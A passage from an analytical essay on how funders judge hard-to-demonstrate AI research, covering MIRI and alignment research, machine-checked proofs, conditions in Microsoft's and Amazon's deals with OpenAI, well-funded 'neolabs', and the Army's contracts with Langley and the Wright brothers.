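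In December 2020 MIRI wrote that the private research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. This doesn't mean that its earlier work on logical induction was a mistake. But MIRI's funding had grown for three years while the newer research was failing, and the public learned of the failure from MIRI itself. In January 2024 MIRI began to prioritize policy work and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) was very unlikely to succeed in time.

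The failure may also have hurt other theorists. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 essay about safety research, writes that MIRI "essentially declared defeat", and that many people took this to mean any similar approach was doomed. Funders who can't judge theoretical work themselves can easily judge the whole subject by one well-known group's opinion of its own results.

### Do funders favour progress they can recognise?

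In that essay, Wentworth (2024), an independent researcher, argues that AI safety as a whole has drifted toward problems on which progress is easy to see. He imagines two newcomers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the hard problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and changes career. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other and gets some small, tangible results. Funders keep paying Bob. Everyone can see that he is making progress on something, though nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a disaster less likely.

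If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left will be working on easier problems, even if every funder and researcher has acted sensibly. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He also describes a cause unrelated to money, so more patient funders wouldn't fix it. A researcher may glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and go back to something easier without quite noticing.

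Wentworth assumes that the field is mostly working on the wrong problems, which some readers rejected. One later reviewer replied that much of what he criticised was sensible prioritisation of problems people could solve, and that the field, including many theoretical approaches, was growing every year. Alice's story also fits poorly with his case against funders. She was right that she was making no progress, so a funder who stopped paying her would have lost little unless a longer grant would have helped her make some.

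Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and governments can understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until somebody solves it. A chatbot that gives out bomb recipes would be an example. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so leaders may release the system anyway. Dai thinks solving legible problems can do harm, because it removes the reasons for delay while the illegible problems remain. He adds that problems leaders can't see are probably also hard for researchers and funders to see, and therefore neglected.

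He concludes that explaining an illegible problem clearly is almost as valuable as solving it. A clear explanation can also help a theorist get funding. MIRI's early writing on AI and human values made an unfamiliar problem easier to understand, and Open Philanthropy's advisers generally agreed that this alone deserved some support.

One commenter raised two good objections. The first doubted that leaders would stop for problems they could see, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". The second asked for examples and suggested that many neglected problems might be neglected for good reason. The argument that funders overlook important work because they can't understand it will appeal just as much to people whose work is unimportant.

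MIRI's grants are some evidence for both sides. Open Philanthropy refused the larger sum in 2016 mainly because it doubted the research, and it asked for a case it could evaluate more easily. But it was also more willing to fund MIRI because the work was unlikely to attract much money from traditional sources. So at least one large funder tried to correct for the bias that Wentworth and Dai describe.

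### How research drifts without a test

Researchers can also fool themselves when nobody is pressing them for results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) frankly describes doing so in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team studies what happens inside trained neural networks. This work is experimental rather than mathematical theory, but its progress is also hard to demonstrate.

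The team put much of its effort in 2024 into sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-describe the activity inside a larger one as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. The researchers hoped each feature would be understandable to people. They measured how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce the original activity with a given number of active features, and they improved that accuracy. But they didn't know how much accuracy they needed, or what higher accuracy implied about whether the method would ever explain a network. They now think they learned little about that question in the first six months.

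The team learned more by using the features for a practical task. They predicted that a detector built from the features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one. This was mostly false. The features were still good for discovering unexpected things inside a network, but the team decided the method didn't justify so much of the field's effort and cut back its own work on it.

Having a number to track all along was not enough to keep the team's research on course. The team now asks of any test whether passing it would convince the researchers that they were closer to their goal. A funder can usefully ask the same question about a milestone without understanding the mathematics.

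The team also recommends limiting open-ended exploration, and aims to start looking for a test after two weeks. That would be very short for most theory, and even the HHMI biologists moved ahead of their peers only after four or five years. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. But the team counts any prediction that could turn out false as a test, even if it has no practical use, and Newton's theory passed many such tests. AIXI and logical induction are harder to test this way because they describe ideal reasoners that nobody can build.

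### Proofs as visible milestones

Systems that write machine-checked proofs now have something to demonstrate. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013 that reduces the need for mathematicians to check their work repeatedly by hand. A mathematician writes each definition and step in Lean's language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so someone who can't follow the proof can still learn that it is correct.

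On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, and this limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the usual estimate.

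A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already checked the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one. Several independent checkers accepted every step, and two of these checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

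Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians were also examining a second attempt, a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared it months earlier, and other mathematicians were still working through it four days after Alpöge's release. The draft was unfinished, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it gives some idea of how much time a machine check can save.

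The check does not show why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A funder can therefore be sure of a result that no specialist yet understands.

Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show a funder whether the theorem matters. People knew the Riemann hypothesis mattered because mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than 160 years and there was a $1 million prize for doing so. MIRI, by contrast, had largely chosen its own problems. Lean could have confirmed the theorems about logical induction, but that wouldn't have settled Open Philanthropy's doubts about whether MIRI's work was important.

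### How much came from formal methods?

General language models seem to have found most of the recent results, with Lean used to check them, which is a change from a few years ago. Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People translated the problems into Lean, and DeepMind's main system then searched for proofs in it. Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists this result among the milestones in Lean's history. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics, reached the same level using Lean.

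OpenAI's largest release supports the same conclusion. On 6 October 2026, the company published hundreds of results on open problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an internal frontier model produced them, using on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and promised more as it obtained them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems, of which the model solved 63% completely and special cases of another 27%. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so the model can't have depended on Lean for all of its discoveries.

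The count is impressive, but a funder should also ask how many problems the model tried. Leech and colleagues report that it tried about 4,000, which makes the success rate about 9%. They also report that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October, and note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

Anthropic worked in a similar way on an earlier, partial result about Riemann's function. It says two of its mathematicians studied Claude's argument while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. Alpöge's later proof relied on Lean much more because it was too long for anyone to check by reading. The ideas in that proof still came from a person and a general model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and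 credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Formal methods may have contributed more than this suggests. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts without a human grader, so it is very useful for training a model as well as testing it. DeepMind trained its 2024 system this way.

It is less certain what a proof shows about general intelligence. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check whether they have succeeded. A funder who took the Riemann proof as a measure of progress toward AGI could be repeating the mistake people made about Deep Blue, although general language models can do far more outside mathematics than Deep Blue could outside chess.

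### Where the money went

Investors have put substantial sums into companies that build proof-writing systems. Harmonic raised $100 million in July 2025, shortly before it announced its gold-level Olympiad result, and another $120 million that November. Axiom raised $64 million around its launch in the autumn of 2025, before it had much to show. The Olympiad result may have helped Harmonic raise the November round, but not the July one, and Axiom's investors were paying mostly for its people and plan. Investors probably also put money in because they hoped that a system that reasons reliably about mathematics would write reliable software, which companies would pay for.

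There is little sign that any of this has helped theories of intelligence. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops and conferences, but these are meant to help mathematicians understand results that AI has produced. The recent proofs show what large trained networks can do, and companies built those networks without needing AIXI or logical induction. A funder might even conclude that such theories are less urgent. A theorist could answer that it is now more important to understand what these systems are, but would still have to persuade the funder without a demonstration.

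Governments can fund formal work for other reasons. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to use proofs to make AI safe enough for critical jobs. Suppose an AI system helps run an electricity grid. People would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overloaded line. The AI would then have to prove that its plan avoids this in the model, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone used the plan.

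David Dalrymple designed the programme and also directed it for ARIA, so the person overseeing the money was a specialist who could follow the idea without a demonstration. General AI models have since become much better at writing proofs, which should make that part of the plan easier, but the plan still needs an accurate model of the grid. If the grid model leaves out how a line behaves in extreme heat, the line can fail even when the AI's proof is valid.

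## Do investors in AI still make their money depend on milestones?

Some of the largest recent investments in AI companies came with conditions, but few seem to have concerned research results. Investors have also given billions of dollars to laboratories that had released nothing. The best-known scientific condition was a clause about AGI in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed on it in 2019, rewrote it twice and removed it in April 2026.

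### The AGI clause

With an ordinary funding milestone, both sides want the project to succeed, because the company gets its next payment and the investor gets a more valuable company. The AGI clause gave Microsoft and OpenAI opposite interests, because it let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* explains that the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

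OpenAI defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify which jobs count or how to compare people with machines. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives thought the AGI clause in the company's contract with OpenAI was "arbitrary and unenforceable". Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed anyway.

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would pass it when its board determined that the company's systems could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share of these profits was $92 billion at the time. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that the total for OpenAI's earliest investors was about $100 billion.

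OpenAI's board only had to find that the company's systems were capable of earning $100 billion. That is a forecast, so it lacks the feature that makes profit look much easier to verify than intelligence, which is that an accountant can check what a company has already earned. Microsoft therefore kept the right to approve the method of calculation. Profit is also a poor measure of generality. A narrow product with no competitors could earn $100 billion, while a very general system might earn little if five other companies sold something similar.

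By 2025 the two chief executives disagreed openly about AGI. Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI would reach it soon. Satya Nadella dismissed this as hype and said that a real test would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. Each man favoured a view that suited his company. OpenAI's executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, although programming is only one kind of economically valuable work.

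The companies tried a different solution in October 2025. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any such declaration, but did not name the experts or describe their test. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner.

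Several other terms still depended on the panel. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights once OpenAI reached AGI, and would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's share is 20%, so if OpenAI's revenue were $20 billion a year, the panel's decision could cost Microsoft $4 billion a year.

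OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost exclusivity. Willison and others took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The immediate reason for the new agreement was commercial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft thought this might break their existing contract.

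Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and billions of dollars would have depended on its decision. When Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, his remark did not change what either company owed the other.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion on 27 February 2026, as part of a $110 billion funding round. According to Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US financial regulator, Amazon would pay $15 billion on 31 March. It could buy another $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, and had to buy them if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. Amazon blacked out the definition of that event in the public copy. The commitment would lapse if Amazon had not invested the money by the end of 2028.

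Amazon would pay the same price for both sets of shares, about $688 per share. The arrangement therefore gave Amazon a right as well as a duty to buy, because it could still pay February's price if OpenAI became more valuable.

While the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported, citing three people involved, that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. The filing confirms the condition about going public and shows that there was another milestone, but we can't tell from it whether that milestone was AGI.

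Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI condition, but Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, as parts of Microsoft's would have done. The reported condition would have required Amazon to pay when AGI was reached, so his statement and the report could both be true.

Amazon had paid OpenAI the full $50 billion by 31 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports the amounts from Amazon's quarterly filing: $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, and $21.3 billion after the end of June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. 张's Chinese article *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had not met the technical condition either.

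Outsiders can't fully check this without knowing what the milestone was, but the timing of the payments is a clue. If OpenAI had reached the milestone, Amazon would have had to buy all the remaining shares within five business days of hearing about it. Amazon bought some in one quarter and the rest in the next, which looks more like a choice. This isn't conclusive, because the agreement also allowed Amazon to buy in parts if the law did not yet permit the whole purchase.

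People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. If these people are right, permission to sell cloud services to OpenAI mattered more to Amazon than any advance toward AGI.

### Commercial and physical conditions

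Amazon's investment in OpenAI was tied closely to its cloud business. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, and promised to use enough of Amazon's Trainium AI chips to draw two gigawatts of power, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Amazon's commitment to buy the remaining shares would end if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended.

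Nvidia promised $30 billion in the same round. Briefly's *Amazon, Nvidia open their wallets to lock in OpenAI orders* suggests that this money also had conditions linked to five gigawatts of computing built on Nvidia's chips. Two gigawatts would be for training models and three for running them.

Physical conditions like these are easy to verify because an engineer can measure how much power a data centre draws, and the two sides don't have to agree on what intelligence is. But a data centre can run at full power while the research inside it fails. Venture investors in Kaplan and Stromberg's older sample made a similar trade-off when they tied payments to hiring an executive.

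A supplier that invests in an AI company may not need a scientific test, because some of its money comes back as sales. In December 2025, when Amazon was discussing a smaller investment of $10 billion in OpenAI, Fortune (2025) quoted a critic, Charles Fitzgerald, who said it looked like "circular financing". Amazon would give OpenAI the money, and OpenAI would spend it on Amazon's cloud. This would add to Amazon's reported revenue, but Amazon would still have to pay to build and power the computers.

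Amazon is also funding Anthropic in stages. It has promised up to $33 billion and had paid $18 billion by the end of July 2026. It spent $10 billion of this on non-voting shares in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. The first $8 billion went into convertible notes. Cornelli and Yosha recommended convertible debt as a guard against exaggerated results, but there is no sign that Amazon chose it for that reason. As with OpenAI, Amazon also sells Anthropic cloud services, including the use of Amazon's own chips.

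Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) reports that Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at about $74 billion at the end of March 2026, before the $10 billion payment. That was more than nine times what Amazon had paid for them. Part of the gain came from adjusting the valuation to reflect what others were paying for similar shares. Most of the gain was unrealized, but its size gives other investors a strong reason to worry about missing a similar opportunity.

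### Raising billions with nothing to show

A neolab is a recent AI company, led by researchers, that raises large sums for long-term research before it has a product. In 2026, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed twelve neolabs in GeekWire. Together they had raised about $30 billion and were valued at about $127 billion. Two had limited releases, and one, the robotics company Physical Intelligence, had a demonstration. He listed no product for the other nine.

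FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* covers six neolabs and has more recent figures for several of them. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that helped produce the AGI timelines behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress.

| Company and best-known founder | Money raised | Released by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever | About $8 billion, including $5 billion in July 2026 | Nothing |
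| Reflection AI, Misha Laskin | About $4.6 billion | A first open-weight model, in October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati | Just over $2 billion | A tool for adapting models, and a mid-ranking model |
| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | $1.1 billion | Nothing |
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion, in March 2026 | Nothing |
| Discovery Loop, Jeff Dean | First round still open | Nothing; founded in August 2026 |

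DeepMind raised money without a result in 2010, when Peter Thiel's firm valued it at about $5 million. Ineffable also had nothing to demonstrate when investors valued it at $5.1 billion, about a thousand times as much. Its valuation was higher because its leader, David Silver, had already run DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and because OpenAI and Anthropic had since shown investors how valuable an AI laboratory could become.

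### What investors judge instead

Etzioni thinks investors are "pricing CVs, not products". About four-fifths of the founders of the twelve companies on his list have PhDs, and former DeepMind staff lead four of the companies. Investors seem to be relying on milestones that the founders reached in earlier jobs. For example, Sutskever helped build AlexNet and led OpenAI's research, and Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it released ChatGPT.

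A founder's record is useful evidence even to a funder who can't follow the research, but it is better evidence about the person than about the new idea. AlphaGo showed that Silver could lead a team that solved a very hard problem with reinforcement learning. Silver now proposes to reach general intelligence with systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human data, and AlphaGo is much weaker evidence that this will work. OpenAI's leaders drew a similarly uncertain conclusion in 2018, when they treated success at Dota as support for their plan to reach AGI through self-play.

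Skilled researchers are valuable even if their project fails. Inflection AI raised $1.5 billion, largely on the reputations of Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman, before Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology in 2024. Etzioni counts this as a failure, and the company did end up as a shell, but backing a team is less risky when a large company is willing to pay for it. Etzioni lists Safe Superintelligence's valuation as $32 billion, or about $640 million for each of its roughly 50 employees.

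Investors may also be paying for a small chance of an enormous success. The investor Howard Marks called this "lottery-ticket thinking" in a December 2025 memo. Suppose Safe Superintelligence will end up either worthless or as valuable as OpenAI, which investors valued at about $852 billion in mid-2026. An investor who buys shares at a $32 billion valuation breaks even on average if the chance of success is just under 4%. If later funding rounds halve the investor's share of the company, the chance must be about 7.5%. An investor could accept such odds without seeing any results, although nobody can reliably tell a 7% chance from a 1% chance.

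Etzioni does a similar calculation for all twelve companies. Early-stage investors aim for ten times their money, so if eleven companies fail, the twelfth has to be worth about $1.3 trillion to meet that target. A second OpenAI at today's valuation would return less than seven times the money to someone who held an equal share of every company. That is still a very good return, but it doesn't account for the shares that the companies will sell to later investors.

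Investors say little in public about why they backed a particular neolab, so most of this is inference from what they bought. Etzioni quotes one direct account, reported by the journalist Derek Thompson, in which an investor called a session with Thinking Machines "the most absurd pitch meeting" because Murati "couldn't answer any questions" about what she was building. This is one unnamed person's version of the meeting, and a founder may have good reasons not to reveal plans to someone who also talks to competitors.

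Nvidia has a different motive from most venture capital firms because it sells the chips that AI companies need. It has invested in nine of Etzioni's twelve companies. Its $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence gave the laboratory priority access to Nvidia's next generation of hardware. The two companies say this will increase the laboratory's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia can profit from that relationship long before anyone knows whether the research has worked.

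### Do milestones return in later rounds?

Etzioni compares neolabs to biotechnology companies, which also spend years on research with no revenue and usually fail. He writes that biotechnology investors pay in tranches tied to scientific results, while neolab investors pay one large sum based on a CV. He expects this mismatch to end in disappointment.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because several neolabs have raised money more than once, and investors could have refused the second time. This is round financing, which Bienz and Hirsch found to be much more common than fixed milestones. But the neolabs' first stage is unusually large, and a company that raises $1 billion at the start can go for years before anyone has a chance to stop it.

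Tranches also work better in biotechnology because a drug trial is an informative test. If a neolab has no comparable test in its first two years, its investors would gain very little from tranches. An investor who insisted on tranches might lose the deal to one who did not.

Later rounds are therefore the best place to see whether results still matter, and the evidence so far is mixed. Reflection's fundraising suggests that they don't. Etzioni lists its valuation as $8 billion, but FutureSearch reports a March 2026 round that valued it at $25 billion before the new money. Reflection did not release its first open-weight model until October. Its visible growth was in staff, from about 60 people in the autumn of 2025 to about 230 a year later.

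Safe Superintelligence also raised its largest sum without releasing anything, though it may have shown Nvidia private results. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, so its investment is weak evidence about what other investors would do.

Thinking Machines seems to have met more resistance. It reportedly tried and failed to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion. This is consistent with the figures from Etzioni and FutureSearch, which show a last confirmed valuation of $12 billion and little money raised beyond the original $2 billion. So even in a very generous market, there are limits to how much a famous founder can raise and at what valuation.

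Thinking Machines has released more than Safe Superintelligence has, so a lack of results may not explain investors' reluctance. Its model, Inkling, ranked thirteenth of about a hundred on testing firm Artificial Analysis's index when it came out. That is respectable for a new company, but it lets investors compare Thinking Machines with the leaders, which they cannot do with a laboratory that publishes nothing. Brooks's journal reviewers were likewise harder on results they could see. Two companies are far too few to show a pattern, and investors may simply have thought that $50 billion was too much.

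Reflection's model scored 30 on the same index, compared with 54 for the model in fifth place. If Reflection still raises money at a higher valuation, that will be much stronger evidence that investors care about something other than these scores.

### Freedom to explore, or a postponed test?

This money has arguably freed researchers from having to produce impressive demonstrations. Etzioni notes that all twelve companies argue, in some form, that larger language models will not be enough to reach AGI. LeCun's company works on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, and Silver's works on learning from experience. A team with a billion dollars and no benchmark to meet can try an approach that may score badly for years, which could counter the narrowing of the field that Koch and Peterson describe.

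Scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute took four or five years to outperform their peers, which also supports patience. A neolab founded in 2025 and judged on the same schedule would not need to show much before 2029 or 2030.

But the institute chose its scientists for what they had already achieved, and the neolabs' investors decide whom to fund in the same way. An unknown researcher with an equally good idea doesn't get the same freedom. Ineffable raised more than 350 times what Goertzel and Yu had requested for their artificial toddler, and it did so in its first round. A few dozen people may now be able to raise money on their reputation, while everyone else still needs a demonstration.

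On the less favourable reading, investors have only postponed the test and will lose more money if a project fails it. Guedj and Scharfstein found that young drug companies with plenty of cash kept developing weak drugs, and a neolab built around its founder's favourite idea has the same reasons to keep going.

Etzioni's examples of companies with celebrated founders include Magic Leap, which raised $3.5 billion over nine years and then released a product that flopped, and Quibi, a video service that raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months. He picked these because they failed, so they don't tell us how often such companies fail. As evidence on the other side, he cites a study of biotechnology companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half failed, but the 319 companies together created over $100 billion in value for shareholders.

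His strongest counterexample is OpenAI, which spent seven years on research before ChatGPT and then reached more than $10 billion in revenue within three years. But OpenAI was tested during those seven years, because Microsoft had seen its Dota program and early language models before investing. OpenAI's history is evidence for funding a laboratory before it has a product, but not for funding one before it has results.

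FutureSearch doubts that patience will pay off, for a different reason. It forecasts when each of the six neolabs will first have a frontier model, one that ranks in the top five on a recognised index or that independent experts judge to be that good. Its median dates are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. Ineffable, Discovery Loop and AMI Labs follow between 2036 and 2039. By then, FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence. It concludes that investing in a neolab is in effect a bet that language models will stop improving.

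This seems right for an investor who needs a neolab to win the race to AGI. Other investors can benefit even if it loses. Nvidia gets a customer, an early investor may sell shares to a later one, and a larger company may buy the team. The forecasts are also very uncertain, ranging from November 2027 to July 2039 for Safe Superintelligence and from September 2030 to never for AMI Labs. FutureSearch accepts that its measure suits AMI Labs badly, because a text-based ranking would miss most of what a world model can do.

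Even so, the dates suggest that the neolabs will have to raise money again before they have much to show. Reflection pays SpaceX $150 million a month to rent computing. All the money it has raised would cover that rent alone for about two and a half years, but FutureSearch's median date for its first frontier model is five years away. AMI Labs would have to make its $1.03 billion last until 2039, which comes to about $80 million a year, or roughly half of what Reflection spends on computing in a month.

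## How did early aviation, nanotechnology, fusion and quantum computing handle the same pressure?

AGI laboratories need money for something nobody has built. Inventors of flying machines had the same problem in the 1890s, and researchers in nanotechnology, fusion and quantum computing have had it since.

### Langley's flying machine

In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered aeroplane for about a kilometre. Two years later, as the United States went to war with Spain, a military committee examined his work and recommended a version that could carry a man. The War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification gave him $25,000 in November 1898 and another $25,000 in December 1899. The Board learned little by splitting the money, because it made the second payment more than three years before the machine was ready.

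In August 1903 Langley's team flew a quarter-size model, and the Army's observer took its success as proof that the design was correct. But if a builder makes every part of a flying machine four times as long, the wings have 16 times the area and the machine weighs 64 times as much, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times the load. Langley's team made the full-size machine extremely light, which left it fragile.

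On 7 October 1903, Langley's team catapulted its aircraft off a houseboat with the engineer Charles Manly aboard, and it dropped into the Potomac. On the second attempt, on 8 December, the rear wings folded and Manly nearly drowned under the wreck. *Rebuilding a Reputation*, an online history of the Smithsonian's quarrel with the Wright brothers, concludes from photographs that the wings were too flimsy. Langley blamed the launching gear and wanted another $25,000 to continue.

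The Board agreed with Langley about the launching gear and viewed the machine much more favourably than outsiders did, but it still ended the project, largely because of hostility in Congress and the press over the crashes. Representative Gilbert Hitchcock told a newspaper that "the only thing he ever made fly was government money". Some wealthy men offered to pay for more tests if they could profit from the results, but Langley had never patented anything and turned them down.

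Langley had to test his aircraft over a public river with reporters watching, whereas an AI company can train a model ten times and show only the best one. The reporters saw the aircraft crash twice, but they had no way to appreciate his team's most impressive result, an engine that weighed 120 pounds and produced about 50 horsepower. The project cost about $73,000, including money from the Smithsonian. Nine days after the second crash, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They had paid for their experiments with earnings from their bicycle business.

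### Why the Wrights would not fly for buyers

In January 1905 the Wrights wrote to their congressman that they had made 105 flights in 1904, and offered to supply the government with flying machines. The Board replied as if they had asked for a research grant, and said it would consider a machine only after somebody had brought it "to the stage of practical operation without expense to the United States".

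The brothers tried again in October, proposing that the Army accept a machine only after it had passed trial flights, at a price that depended on how well it flew. According to *The Wright Brothers*, a biography that reprints the letters, the Board first asked for drawings so it could judge whether the machine was practical. The Board then declined to set any requirements until somebody had shown it a machine that could fly level and carry an operator.

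The biography treats this as foolish. The Board had reasons to be careful, since it received many proposals from cranks and Congress had recently mocked it over Langley. But the Wrights asked for no money in advance, so the Board would have risked little more than embarrassment by agreeing to a trial.

The Wrights could have settled the matter by flying for a few officers, but they refused to fly for any buyer who had not signed a contract because they feared someone would copy the machine. According to *What Dreams We Have*, the National Park Service's history of the brothers in Dayton, they thought buyers were protected enough, since a buyer would owe nothing if the machine failed to perform as promised. Britain's military attaché wanted to see a flight first, and the talks failed.

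In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the general problem. Buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they know what it is, and then they no longer need to pay for it. A patent helps, but the Wrights didn't receive theirs until May 1906 and expected enforcing it to be expensive.

The Wrights offered witnesses instead of a demonstration flight. A French syndicate signed a $200,000 contract in December 1905 and deposited $5,000. The following spring the French government sent a commission, mostly army officers and embassy staff, to Dayton. The commission asked to see a flight but was given only photographs and conversations with people who had seen one. Its members believed the Wrights and recommended the purchase. But the crisis over Morocco that had made France eager to buy was over, and the French now wanted a one-year extension and a guaranteed altitude of 600 feet. The Wrights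 refused, and the deal collapsed.

Scientific American, which had doubted the Wrights' flights in print, sent questionnaires to 17 witnesses. Eleven replied, and the magazine changed its mind, but the testimony didn't produce a sale. The Wrights' machine stayed on the ground for almost three years. According to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Failed*, much of the world thought by then that they were frauds.

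### Paying for measured speed

In late 1907 Wilbur Wright told Army officials that he and his brother would sell a machine for $25,000, a quarter of what they had asked that spring. On 23 December the U.S. Army Signal Corps published *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486*, an invitation to bid. The machine had to carry two people, stay up for an hour, and land fit to take off again at once. The Army would pay the full price for a speed of 40 miles per hour, with 10% less for each mile per hour below that, down to 36, and 10% more for each one above, up to 44. It would reject any machine slower than 36 miles per hour and pay nothing before a successful trial. It also promised not to show one bidder's plans to another.

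The Wrights had not yet carried a passenger or flown faster than about 35 miles per hour, so the Army was asking for more than they had done. The Army received 41 bids. Most bidders dropped out when they had to deposit 10% of their price, which was an easy way to screen out people who had nothing to sell. Of the three who paid, one withdrew immediately, and another, Augustus Herring, bid $20,000 but never produced a machine for the trials.

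In September 1908 a propeller cracked during a flight at Fort Myer, Virginia. The crash badly injured Orville Wright and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. This was much worse than anything that had happened to Langley, but the Army only postponed the trials. The Army had already seen the plane fly, and had not spent $50,000 of public money on it that Congress could criticize.

Orville Wright flew the speed trial on 30 July 1909, in front of about 7,000 people. Bradsher (2019), in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*, gives the official speeds as 37.735 miles per hour on the way out and 47.431 on the way back. The judges averaged these to get 42.583, which earned the brothers a $5,000 bonus. If they had divided the total distance by the total time, the speed would have been about 42.03, only just enough for the same bonus. The result depended partly on the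 method of calculation, but the Army and the Wrights had no serious disagreement about whether the machine had passed.

The contract paid only after a successful flight, so the Army didn't have to believe the Wrights or understand their machine. The Wrights could show it to a crowd because they already had a buyer. But the Army was paying for a nearly finished invention. Langley couldn't have used such a contract because he needed money to build his machine.

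The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had no equivalent of miles per hour, so it always depended on somebody's judgement.

### Prizes for short flights

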